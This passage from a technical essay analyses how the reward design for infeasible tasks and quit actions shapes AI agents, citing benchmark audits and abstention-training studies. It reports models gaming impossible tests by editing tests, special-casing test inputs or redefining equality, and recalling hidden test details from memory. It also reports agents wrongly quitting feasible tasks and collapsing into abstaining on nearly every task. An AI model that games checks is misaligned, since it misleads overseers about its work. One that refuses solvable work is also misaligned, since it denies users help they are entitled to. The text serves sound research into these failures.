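| Infeasible by design, and labelled | to quit | to quit, if the designer counts quitting as the right answer |
| Infeasible by accident | nothing, because the task shouldn't be there | nothing, or to cheat |
| Beyond the present agent | to keep practising | nothing until an attempt succeeds |

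When every attempt in a group scores zero, training on that group has no effect, but the attempts still use compute. In the running example with free steps and a 100-step budget, the 20% of tasks that are infeasible take up 71% of the steps.

With a step penalty, the agent learns to quit instead. Quitting is right on an impossible task, but it cuts off useful practice on a task the agent could learn.

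If the completion check is loose, an agent trained on impossible tasks learns to fabricate solutions. On a feasible task, the agent can also be rewarded for real solutions, but any attempt that passes the check on an impossible task must be false.

Counting failures is a poor way to tell an infeasible task from a hard one. An agent that solves a task in 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. *OSExpert* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that records its persistent failures as limits on its skills. This record is useful for deciding what to attempt now, but it would have to change as the agent improved.

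### How many tasks are impossible by accident

SWE-bench Verified is a good test case because its makers had already tried to remove the faulty problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 software problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what happened when at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

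- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the instructions didn't specify. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

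The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that group. All 82 came with a human-written fix that passed the tests, so a passing reference solution does not show that someone could solve the task from its description.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers put it at 34.1%. Some of the broken tasks are still possible because their main fault is that their tests are too lenient. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the first review and 9.4% in the second. The other broken tasks,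 about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly have faults that would make an honest solution fail.

Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If a quarter had been strictly impossible, no model could have passed more than about 75%, so models must be passing some of that quarter. They may pass some of these from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If this had happened in training, the reward would have reinforced guessing what the hidden tests checked for.

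Both audits cover benchmarks, and training sets may differ. But if a designer collects tasks from code repositories in the same way and doesn't have several engineers check each one, the training set will probably have at least as many faults.

Dropping every task that the agent keeps failing can remove sound but difficult tasks, which are the ones a strong agent most needs to practise on. Among the 138 audited problems, this rule would have removed 56 such tasks along with the 82 faulty ones.

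### What models do when the tests are wrong

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible to see whether models would cheat. They changed one expected result in a test, or added a second test that contradicted the first, so that no program could both follow the instructions and pass. For tasks based on SWE-bench, they confirmed that the original correct fix failed the altered tests. They told the models to follow the written instructions when the tests contradicted them, and to stop if the tests were faulty, so every pass counts as cheating.

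GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter, single-file problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

Replacing loose instructions with strict ones reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.

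Giving agents a way to stop worked much better. In the main experiment, the software sent agents back to work after each failed submission, even though the instructions told them to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention, which ended the run at once, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. This suggests that much of the cheating came from models that would have stopped if they'd had an action for doing so. That can't be the whole explanation, because the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

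The experiment shows how often a training program would have rewarded cheating on such tasks if it had relied on the test results. However, the experiment used 2025 models and didn't train any of them.

### When the right answer is "impossible"

Some benchmarks include infeasible tasks to see whether agents recognise them. In *OSWorld* (2024), which tests agents on real desktop software, 30 of the 369 tasks (8.1%) are infeasible. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), 46 of the 910 web tasks (5.1%) are infeasible.

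If a benchmark gives full credit for declaring an infeasible task impossible, an agent that declares every task impossible earns a score equal to the share of tasks that are infeasible, which would be 8.1% on OSWorld. VisualWebArena makes this strategy harder by requiring the agent to say why the task is impossible and checking the reason.

The problem is much worse in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the booking unchanged, just like an agent that refuses the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

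Telling an agent that impossible tasks exist can also make it give up too often. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) included such a hint in its instructions for web tasks, and GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible. GPT-4 is now old, but the result shows why a benchmark needs to report how often agents quit feasible tasks as well as how often they quit infeasible ones.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three strong models on ordinary tool-use tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks, each with a feasible original. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible.

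Nine models then had to decide whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%, the highest. On the infeasible versions of τ-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead 99.1% of the time. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the rate from an average of 54.6% to 17.5%.

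An agent that always stopped would score perfectly on this measure. The two models with the lowest rates also solved the fewest original tasks, so better judgement may not fully explain their caution. Cheng and colleagues found that several models could give correct answers after losing the tools they needed, apparently because they had learned the datasets. Comparable results for agents that operate a screen are harder to find.

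### When always quitting beats always trying

The same shortcut is available in training. Let the quit credit be the reward for quitting on an infeasible task, and suppose that quitting on a feasible task earns nothing. Always quitting then earns more than always trying if

infeasible share × quit credit > feasible share × success rate

With a quit credit of 1, trying is as good as quitting only if the agent succeeds on at least the following share of feasible tasks.

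| Infeasible share | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 8.1% (OSWorld) | 9% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

At an even split, any agent that sometimes fails on feasible tasks does better by quitting everything than by trying everything. The half-trained agent in the running example (h = 0.02) also risks learning to quit everything when it has a budget of 10 free steps. It solves 18% of feasible tasks and would need 25% to break even, so trying earns 0.15 on average and quitting earns 0.20.

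But these are the two crudest possible policies, and others beat both. If the half-trained agent worked for ten steps and then quit whatever it hadn't solved, it would collect both sums and earn 0.35. An agent that could tell some infeasible tasks from feasible ones would also do better. The break-even shows when a beginner could be drawn into quitting everything, but it doesn't prove that training will end that way.

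*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) makes a similar calculation for its training method, UnsolvableRL. If half the problems are unsolvable and the model solves 10% of the rest, trying every problem earns an average of 0.05 and rejecting every problem earns 0.50. The method therefore subtracts 0.5 when the model calls a solvable problem unsolvable. The paper argues that this keeps the model from learning to reject everything, but a model that can't tell which problems are solvable would still earn 0.25 by doing so. The penalty would have to be 0.9 for trying to earn as much as rejecting. A penalty of 0.5 helps only once the model can partly tell the problems apart. At a 10% success rate, it makes trying worthwhile when the model thinks a problem has less than a 37.5% chance of being unsolvable, compared with 9% without the penalty.

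### What happened when researchers added unsolvable problems

The UnsolvableRL experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The training set, drawn from UnsolvableQA, had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, covering logic puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics. For most of the puzzles, a program could prove that no solution existed. To create the unsolvable mathematics problems, a language model took a solved problem, inserted a contradiction into the solution and wrote a new problem to match.

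The comparison model trained for the same number of steps on the solvable problems only.

| Model | Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none | 48.4% | 36.3% |
| | solvable only | 65.9% | 41.7% |
| | both kinds, same number of steps | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| | both kinds, final model | 69.5% | 90.9% |
| 1.7B | none | 24.5% | 37.6% |
| | solvable only | 27.9% | 1.5% |
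| | both kinds, same number of steps | 26.9% | 75.9% |
| | both kinds, final model | 28.3% | 79.4% |

The fall from 37.6% to 1.5%, which the paper calls capability collapse, happened only in the smaller model. The larger model improved slightly on average without seeing any unsolvable problems, mostly because it got better at mazes, although it got worse at recognising contradictions in mathematics. With only solvable problems in the training data, the model could never earn a reward by answering "unsolvable", and the method penalised it for doing so. Some of the collapse may therefore come from that penalty, and a plain binary reward might have had a weaker effect.

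The smaller model's recovery looks less impressive when compared with always quitting. A model that called every task unsolvable would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, averaging 50%. The final 1.7B model averages 53.9%. On mazes, it solved 8.6% of the solvable ones and recognised 96.8% of the unsolvable ones, close to what it would get by rejecting every maze. The final 4B model averages 80.3%, so it clearly learned to distinguish solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

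The mathematics result in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* is less certain. One table gives 85.0% for recognising unsolvable competition problems, but the paper's other averages imply about 63%. The model could also earn a separate reward for saying a problem was beyond its abilities. It never said this on the competition problems, although it failed about 31% of the solvable ones. Learning to spot contradictions in problems apparently didn't teach it to recognise which solvable problems were too hard for it.

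Shi and colleagues replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set with unanswerable problems. They had o3-mini create these by altering problems from a set of about 40,000, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. Every question included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if appropriate. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

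When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable problems of the same kind rose from 1% to 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 75%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 1%. When the share was 30%, it refused about 90% of the time on average across the unanswerable tests. This may be because the small model rarely refused at the start, so training had few refusals to reinforce. A model that refuses 1% of the time produces a refusal in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

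Adding more unanswerable problems to the training set lowered accuracy on answerable ones. At 10% unanswerable, most models lost between zero and five percentage points on each test, though Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy was about 25%, down from 36% with none. By the break-even formula, Llama would have received more reward for refusing everything than for answering everything. It continued to answer because it could distinguish the two kinds of problem well enough to get more reward by answering some and refusing others.

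Faulty labels may account for some of the lost accuracy. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% to be correct. Some of the remaining problems were still answerable, so the reward would have punished correct solutions to them.

Training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 1% to 94%. We can't tell how much of that gain was good judgement, because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues nevertheless take such gains as evidence that the models learned to reason about uncertainty.

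### Why impossible tasks need solvable twins

An agent learns the easiest way to predict which tasks reward quitting. If a designer takes feasible tasks from real users but writes the infeasible ones, the agent may learn to quit whenever a task has the designer's style, without checking whether the task is feasible. It would get nearly all the reward for quitting in training, then persist on impossible requests from real users, which don't have that style.

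Obvious contradictions cause the same trouble. If an altered problem asks about a clock showing 25:15, the model can reject it without doing any mathematics. To avoid such cases, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini select a suitable alteration for each problem or make none.

A matched pair is a feasible task and a version of it that differs only in what makes it impossible. In UnsolvableQA, a program makes an unsolvable maze by blocking a point on the route through a solvable one, then confirms that no detour exists. The agent may have to explore a long way before it finds the obstruction.

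A short calculation from *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, offered as a hypothesis about the collapse, also helps to explain why pairs work. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers describing how the model represents problem x internally, and suppose its tendency to call x unsolvable depends on a weighted sum of those numbers. Training on a solvable problem s pushes that tendency down. The effect on an unsolvable problem u is then proportional to

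−P(s) × (φ(s) · φ(u))

where P(s) is the model's current probability of calling s unsolvable, and the last term is large when the model represents the two problems similarly. A small model may represent them very similarly, so that learning not to reject s also teaches it not to reject u.

If the training set also includes u, the reward on u pushes the tendency up. When the two pushes are equally strong, their combined direction is φ(u) − φ(s). Features the twins share, such as topic, length and style, cancel, and the model learns from the difference between them.

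Pairing an impossible task with a feasible twin only helps if the agent can't tell them apart by something other than feasibility. Deleting a fact shortens the problem, and removing a tool shortens the tool list, so an agent could learn to quit when either is short. The designer could delete an irrelevant fact or tool from the feasible twin to match. Similarly, if a language model wrote the unsolvable mathematics problems, it should also rewrite the solvable ones so that the wording doesn't reveal which is which. The designer can also give credit for a pair only when the agent gets both versions right, so that always quitting and always trying both score zero.

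### Choosing the share

The share of impossible tasks in training also affects how long the agent persists when it can't tell whether a task is possible. Suppose the agent in the running example trains with the usual step penalty of 0.02 and no quit credit, and learns the best stopping point for its training set. It then works on a set of tasks, 20% of which are impossible.

| Infeasible share in training | Gives up after | Tasks solved in use | Net value in use |
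|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never (100-step budget) | 80.0% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 42 failures | 79.0% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 27 failures | 75.3% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 14 failures | 61.7% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 6 failures | 37.5% | 0.28 |

Training works best when the share of impossible tasks matches the share the agent will meet in use, but any share from 5% to 50% comes within 0.06 per task of the best result. Leaving impossible tasks out does far more harm than getting the share somewhat wrong. For a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, 10% seems a reasonable starting point based on Shi and colleagues' evidence, with more for a model that hardly ever refuses.

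The designer should also count tasks that are impossible by accident. If 15% of an existing training set is already impossible and the designer replaces a tenth of the set with labelled infeasible tasks, the total share of impossible tasks is 23.5%. Under a step penalty, all of those tasks push the agent towards quitting, but only the labelled ones have feasible twins from which it can learn when not to quit.

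## Add a quit action and set its reward

A reward for quitting only on tasks labelled infeasible misses many important cases, namely tasks that are possible but too hard for the current agent. Nobody labels these tasks, and the labels would go out of date as the agent improved. A simpler reward needs no labels and gives +1 for a correct result, 0 for quitting and −λ for a wrong result, where λ is a penalty the designer chooses.

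### The chance of success at which to quit

Suppose the agent has an answer that is right with probability p. Submitting it earns, on average,

p − λ × (1 − p)

Quitting earns 0, so submitting is better when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. With λ = 1, the agent should submit if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 82%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. Setting λ to zero brings back the binary reward.

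The right λ is the harm of a wrong result divided by the benefit of a correct one, both compared with what happens when the agent quits. Suppose a person does the task in 20 minutes whenever the agent quits. A correct result saves those 20 minutes. A wrong one goes unnoticed until someone has to spend 90 minutes undoing the damage before doing the task by hand, so λ is 90/20, or 4.5. If someone instead spends 5 minutes checking every result, a correct result saves 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes 5. Then λ is only 1/3, and a 25% chance of being right is enough to justify submitting a result.

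Some researchers fix the penalty for errors at 1 and vary the quit credit, r. The threshold is then (1 + r)/2, the same as when λ is (1 + r)/(1 − r). For example, a credit of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 3. In group-relative training, the two versions produce identical advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in zero point and scale.

### How a group of attempts applies the rule

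Under the binary reward, the agent learned nothing from a group of attempts with no success. With the quit action and λ = 1, if six of eight attempts give wrong answers and two quit, the mean reward is −0.75. Each quit then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so the agent can learn to quit on the tasks it never solves.

If s of the eight attempts succeed and w are wrong, the mean reward is (s − λw)/8. A quit earns 0, so its advantage is positive when s is less than λw, or equivalently when the share of submitted answers that were right is below λ/(1 + λ). Training therefore applies Chow's rule to the agent's own success rate on each task, and nobody has to estimate p. With two successes, three wrong answers and three quits, 40% of the submitted answers were right. Training then makes quitting more likely if λ is 1, where the threshold is 50%, but less likely if λ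 is 0.5, where the threshold is 33%.

### How many wrong answers the penalty prevents

*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) was an early test of a quit action. Its agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who lives in which city. It started at the subject of the question and could take up to three steps to find an answer. In a graph from Amazon's Alexa assistant, it could not reach the answer to 15.6% of questions within that limit. Godin and colleagues let the agent choose "no answer" at every step and set the rewards at +10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one.

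On a public graph, the agent without a quit action answered 24.8% of questions correctly and 75.3% wrongly. With it, the agent answered 23.5% correctly and 35.0% wrongly, and declined the rest. For every hundred questions, it gave about 40 fewer wrong answers and just over one fewer correct answer.

But these rewards correspond to λ = 0.01, so a rational agent would quit only when its chance of being right was below 1%. This agent quit on 42% of questions. When Godin and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer to 0.625, which raises the threshold to 14%, the agent answered almost no questions. It may have rarely found correct answers early in training, and so learned to quit before it had learned to answer. When it was first trained on known routes to the answers, its share of correct answers rose to 27.4% and its share of wrong ones fell to 29.2%, which fits this explanation.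 Chow's rule describes the best policy for a given reward, but training may not reach that policy.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied the idea to language models with λ = 1. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows averages over the four sets when the models could consult retrieved documents.

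| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| | two-valued reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| | three-valued reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% |
| | two-valued reward | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| | three-valued reward | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

Training Llama with the three-valued reward instead of the two-valued one reduced its correct answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 28.9 points. If we assume these reductions came from questions it newly declined, it would have answered about 21% of those questions correctly, far below the 50% threshold. The figure for Qwen is about 22%. Both models therefore mostly declined questions they would have answered incorrectly.

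Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times before training. This slightly lowered the average score, perhaps because the labels didn't change as the model learned.

An accurate completion check matters even more once errors carry a penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions, probably because the rule rejected correct answers for their wording. If a check rejects 44% of correct answers, as the rule-based checks for web agents did, then with λ = 1 an answer is worth submitting only if it is at least 89% likely to be right, and with λ = 4.5 even an answer that is certain to be right isn't worth submitting.

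### How the size of the penalty changes the agent

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and treat λ as a setting to adjust for each use. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different λ, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They then tested each copy 16 times on 2,538 other problems.

| λ in training | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
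|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

The first step up in λ removes almost half of the wrong answers and less than one point of correct ones. The last step, from λ = 5 to λ = 10, removes 2.5 points of wrong answers and 19 points of correct ones, so about 88% of the answers it withholds would have been correct. Withholding them is still right for an operator with λ = 10, whose threshold for answering is 91%, but not for an operator with λ = 5.

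An approximate λ is usually good enough. Mohamadi and colleagues scored every copy under every penalty. The copy trained with λ = 2 came within 0.03 of the best score for each penalty from 0 to 5, but was 0.12 below the best when the penalty was 10. The copy trained with λ = 10 scored best at that penalty, but was about 0.2 below the best when the penalty was 1.

Smaller models can be much more sensitive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on about 8,000 questions, using medical entrance exams for one set of experiments. It fixed the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the quit credit.

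| Quit credit | Equivalent λ | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen-3-4B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49% / 0% / 51% | 61% / 0% / 39% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46% / 7% / 46% | 60% / 7% / 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% / 78% / 6% | 56% / 16% / 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 48% / 41% / 10% |

Granite goes from answering nearly everything to answering nothing as the threshold rises from 38% to 65%. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. Its behaviour may be reasonable if it can barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because an agent with that accuracy should then switch abruptly from answering to quitting when the threshold passes 47%. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy and changed more gradually. With about 100 test questions, each percentage could be off by about ten points, but the difference between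 7% and 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Raising the quit credit from 0 to 0.5 on CRAG increased Llama's abstention rate from 24.0% to 33.7% and cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%. They call this excessive abstention, but they scored it with λ = 1. A credit of 0.5 implies λ = 3, and for an operator with that λ, the more cautious model scores better.

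No value of λ helps if the model never tries quitting. On mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, and reinforcement learning with a quit credit of −0.25 reduced that to zero. Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain by imitation first, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", which showed it how to abstain but not on which problems. After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5, it answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. The model that had only reinforcement learning got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the version that first learned to abstain gave up 31 correct answers per 100 problems to avoid 8 wrong ones. Jha and colleagues compare it with the untrained model instead, which makes the result look better. Giving up that many correct answers is worthwhile only if λ is above about 3.9, but the reward implied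 a λ of a third.

### Telling a model about the penalty

Stating λ in the instructions would be much easier than training a model for it. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option to say "I don't know". They told the models how many points a wrong answer would lose (1, 5, 25 or 100) and asked for the answer with the highest expected score.

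On 1,273 medical questions, none of the models abstained under any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages about −5 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. Abstention also stayed near zero on school mathematics. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

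Overconfidence may explain part of this, because a model that wrongly estimates a 99.9% chance of being right should answer. But it can't explain every case. In one response, DeepSeek-V3 identified a question as ambiguous, considered the five-point penalty and called "I don't know" the safest choice, then submitted a wrong number. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

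Training a single model to respond to a stated penalty also worked poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues varied λ from problem to problem during training and included it in each prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. With this kind of reward, a designer currently has to choose λ before training. Alternatively, a designer can use a different reward to train the model to report its confidence, then set the threshold later.

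### Quitting partway through a task

Chow's rule assumes that the agent must submit or quit now, but an agent in the middle of a task can also keep working. Suppose a coding agent has a draft with a 60% chance of being right and λ is 4.5. Submitting earns −1.2 on average, so quitting looks better. But suppose the agent can use one more step, which reduces its reward by 0.02, to run a test that reveals whether the draft is right. Submitting after a pass and quitting after a failure then earns 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 on average.

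With λ = 0, the same agent should submit without running the test, since a wrong submission carries no penalty. A penalty for errors therefore makes an agent quit more and also gives it a reason to check its work, which may make some episodes longer.

The general comparison is between the quit credit and the value of continuing, including the option to quit later. Davidov and colleagues add their fixed quit reward, r, to a binary reward for answers. If the agent quits on a share a of attempts and gets a share S of the others right, its average reward is

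a × r + (1 − a) × S

Quitting an attempt raises this average only if the attempt's probability of success is below r. For an agent choosing between quitting and finishing, r = 0.8 gives the same threshold as λ = 4.

In their experiments, a separate program halted the language model using the success estimates described earlier, and the model itself wasn't trained to quit. The earlier result for Phi-3 on competition problems also held for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43% of the problems when it was never halted. When the program halted 90% of attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best method that decided at one fixed point. But the model then solved only about 9% of all the problems, so halting this often suits an operator with a good fallback. On easier school problems, halting 10% of attempts raised accuracy among the rest from 87–88%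 to 92%.

A method that decides from the question alone saves the most computing, because it never starts the attempts it rejects. The token-by-token rule waits for evidence but still achieved most of that saving. It saved 63–86% as many tokens as the question-only method at a 10% quit rate, and 92–95% as many at a 90% rate. On average, it quit during the first half of the response.

Davidov and colleagues also tested the rule on prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text. Halting 30% of responses left no toxic ones in the test, while the best alternative had to discard 60% to do as well.

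### Why credit for quitting doesn't save effort by itself

Davidov and colleagues' program quits as soon as the estimate falls below its threshold. An agent trained on the three-valued reward gains nothing by quitting that early if steps carry no penalty. Quitting earns the same reward at step 1 as at step 100, and any further step might turn up a solution, so the agent's best plan is to use the whole budget and quit at the last step.

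With a budget of 100 free steps, the penalty makes the agent in the running example quit the 20% of tasks it doesn't solve instead of falsely claiming success. The agent still solves 80.0% of tasks and still averages 28 steps per task, so the penalty doesn't reduce wasted effort.

The abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues collected on logic puzzles look like late quits of this kind. The researchers read 44 of them. In 59%, the model gave time or effort as its reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." Only 14% came after its reasoning reached a logical impasse. The instructions told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens, and an answer that ran past the limit lost half of λ. The model therefore had a reason to quit just before the limit, but none to quit much earlier.

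Many of those quits were also unnecessary. When the λ = 1 model abstained on a puzzle, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 times. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About 79% of the new answers were correct. The model had often said "I don't know" because one line of reasoning failed, even though it could solve the puzzle on another attempt.

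When each step carries a penalty, the quit credit also affects when the agent stops. With the usual penalty of 0.02 per step, a credit of 0.3 makes the agent in the running example quit after 22 failed steps instead of 27, the same change that a 30% chance of a false pass caused. If quitting produces nothing of value, the agent is stopping five steps too early.

Here the two versions of the three-valued reward are no longer equivalent. Rewards of +1, 0.3 and −1 set the same threshold for submitting as rewards of +1, 0 and −1.86. But with a step penalty of 0.02, the agent quits after 22 failures under the first set and after 27 under the second. Converting the first set to the second also requires rescaling the step penalty from 0.02 to about 0.029. Unless quitting has a value of its own, it is simpler to leave its reward at zero, set λ from the harm of errors and set the step penalty from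 the resources a step actually uses.

When quitting earned nothing, a 2% discount per step on later rewards never made it worthwhile. But if quitting earns a credit of 0.3, discounted at the same rate, each step of waiting shrinks that credit, so the agent quits after 36 failures even though steps carry no penalty.

### Setting a price for help

Quitting has value when someone else takes over the task. Suppose a stronger model would succeed 90% of the time and the designer deducts 0.2 for using it. Asking that model for help is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if its errors carry no penalty. With an error penalty of λ = 1, its 10% chance of error lowers this to 0.6. The designer can treat asking for help as another quit action and set its reward to that value.

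Mohamadi and colleagues tried a version of this after training. They gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 copy first and passed it to the copy with the next lower penalty whenever one abstained. This sequence got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 88.5% for the λ = 0 copy alone. A majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 copy got 91.1% right but needed about ten times as many queries as the sequence. None of the copies had learned when to pass a problem on, because training gave a reward of 0 for abstaining whether or not another model could help.

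A fixed reward for asking for help is also only an approximation, because help is worth less on a task that may be infeasible. Suppose a helper solves 90% of the solvable tasks in the running example and none of the others, and each request subtracts 0.2 from the reward. Asking at the start is then worth 0.52 on average. If the designer sets the reward for asking at 0.52, the agent works alone for 17 failures first. By then the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to 40%, and help is worth only 0.16. An agent that accounted for this would ask after 7 failures, for a net value of 0.53 per task. The agent with the fixed reward gets slightly less, 0.52, which is no more than it would have gotten by asking immediately. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the reward for quitting depend on the state of the work, which they leave to future research.

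## Stop the quit reward from being exploited

The three-valued reward sets the right threshold for an agent that works out the average reward of each choice, but a learning agent doesn't do this. Training reinforces whatever scored above its group's average, and early on that is often quitting, because quitting takes no skill. In the worst case, called abstention collapse, the agent learns to quit on nearly every task, including ones it can solve.

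Even a very small credit for quitting can train an agent to quit almost every time. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require several facts. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a reply that there wasn't enough information earned a fixed credit. With a credit of zero, the trained agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly and quit on 1.7%. With a credit of 0.05, it quit on 99.9% and answered none correctly, although a rational agent would quit only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

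### Why quits win when every answer is wrong

In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two quits, each quit had an advantage of +1.73 with λ = 1. The advantage is the same for every positive λ, because the mean (−0.75λ) and the standard deviation (0.43λ) are both proportional to λ. It is also the same if a wrong answer earns 0 and a quit earns 0.05. As with very small step penalties, a designer who chooses a tiny credit to be safe still encourages quitting just as strongly in any group without a success.

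This can teach the agent to quit even when answering earns more on average. Suppose four attempts quit, each for a credit of 0.05, and four answer a question that the agent gets right 10% of the time. Answering earns 0.10 on average, twice as much as quitting. But there is a 66% chance that all four answers are wrong, which gives each quit an advantage of +1. If one answer is right, each quit has an advantage of −0.31. The average advantage of a quit over all outcomes is +0.54, so training makes quitting more likely. With this mix of attempts, the agent has to be right about 26% of the time before training makes answering more likely.

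Dividing by the standard deviation causes this error. If the training program only subtracted the mean, a quit would have an average advantage of −0.025, and training would correctly favour answering.

To check how common such groups are, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Among groups that contained a quit and at least one other kind of response, those with only quits and wrong answers dominated. When they trained Llama with the three-valued reward (+1, 0 and −1), its accuracy fell early in training. At a batch size of 64, the model soon quit on every question, and learning stopped because all the rewards in each group were identical.

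### When only one attempt answers

Once quitting is common, many groups contain a single answer. With seven quits and one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. An agent that is right with probability p therefore gets an average advantage for answering of

2.65 × p − 2.65 × (1 − p) = 2.65 × (2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half, so the learned threshold moves to 50% whatever the designer intended.

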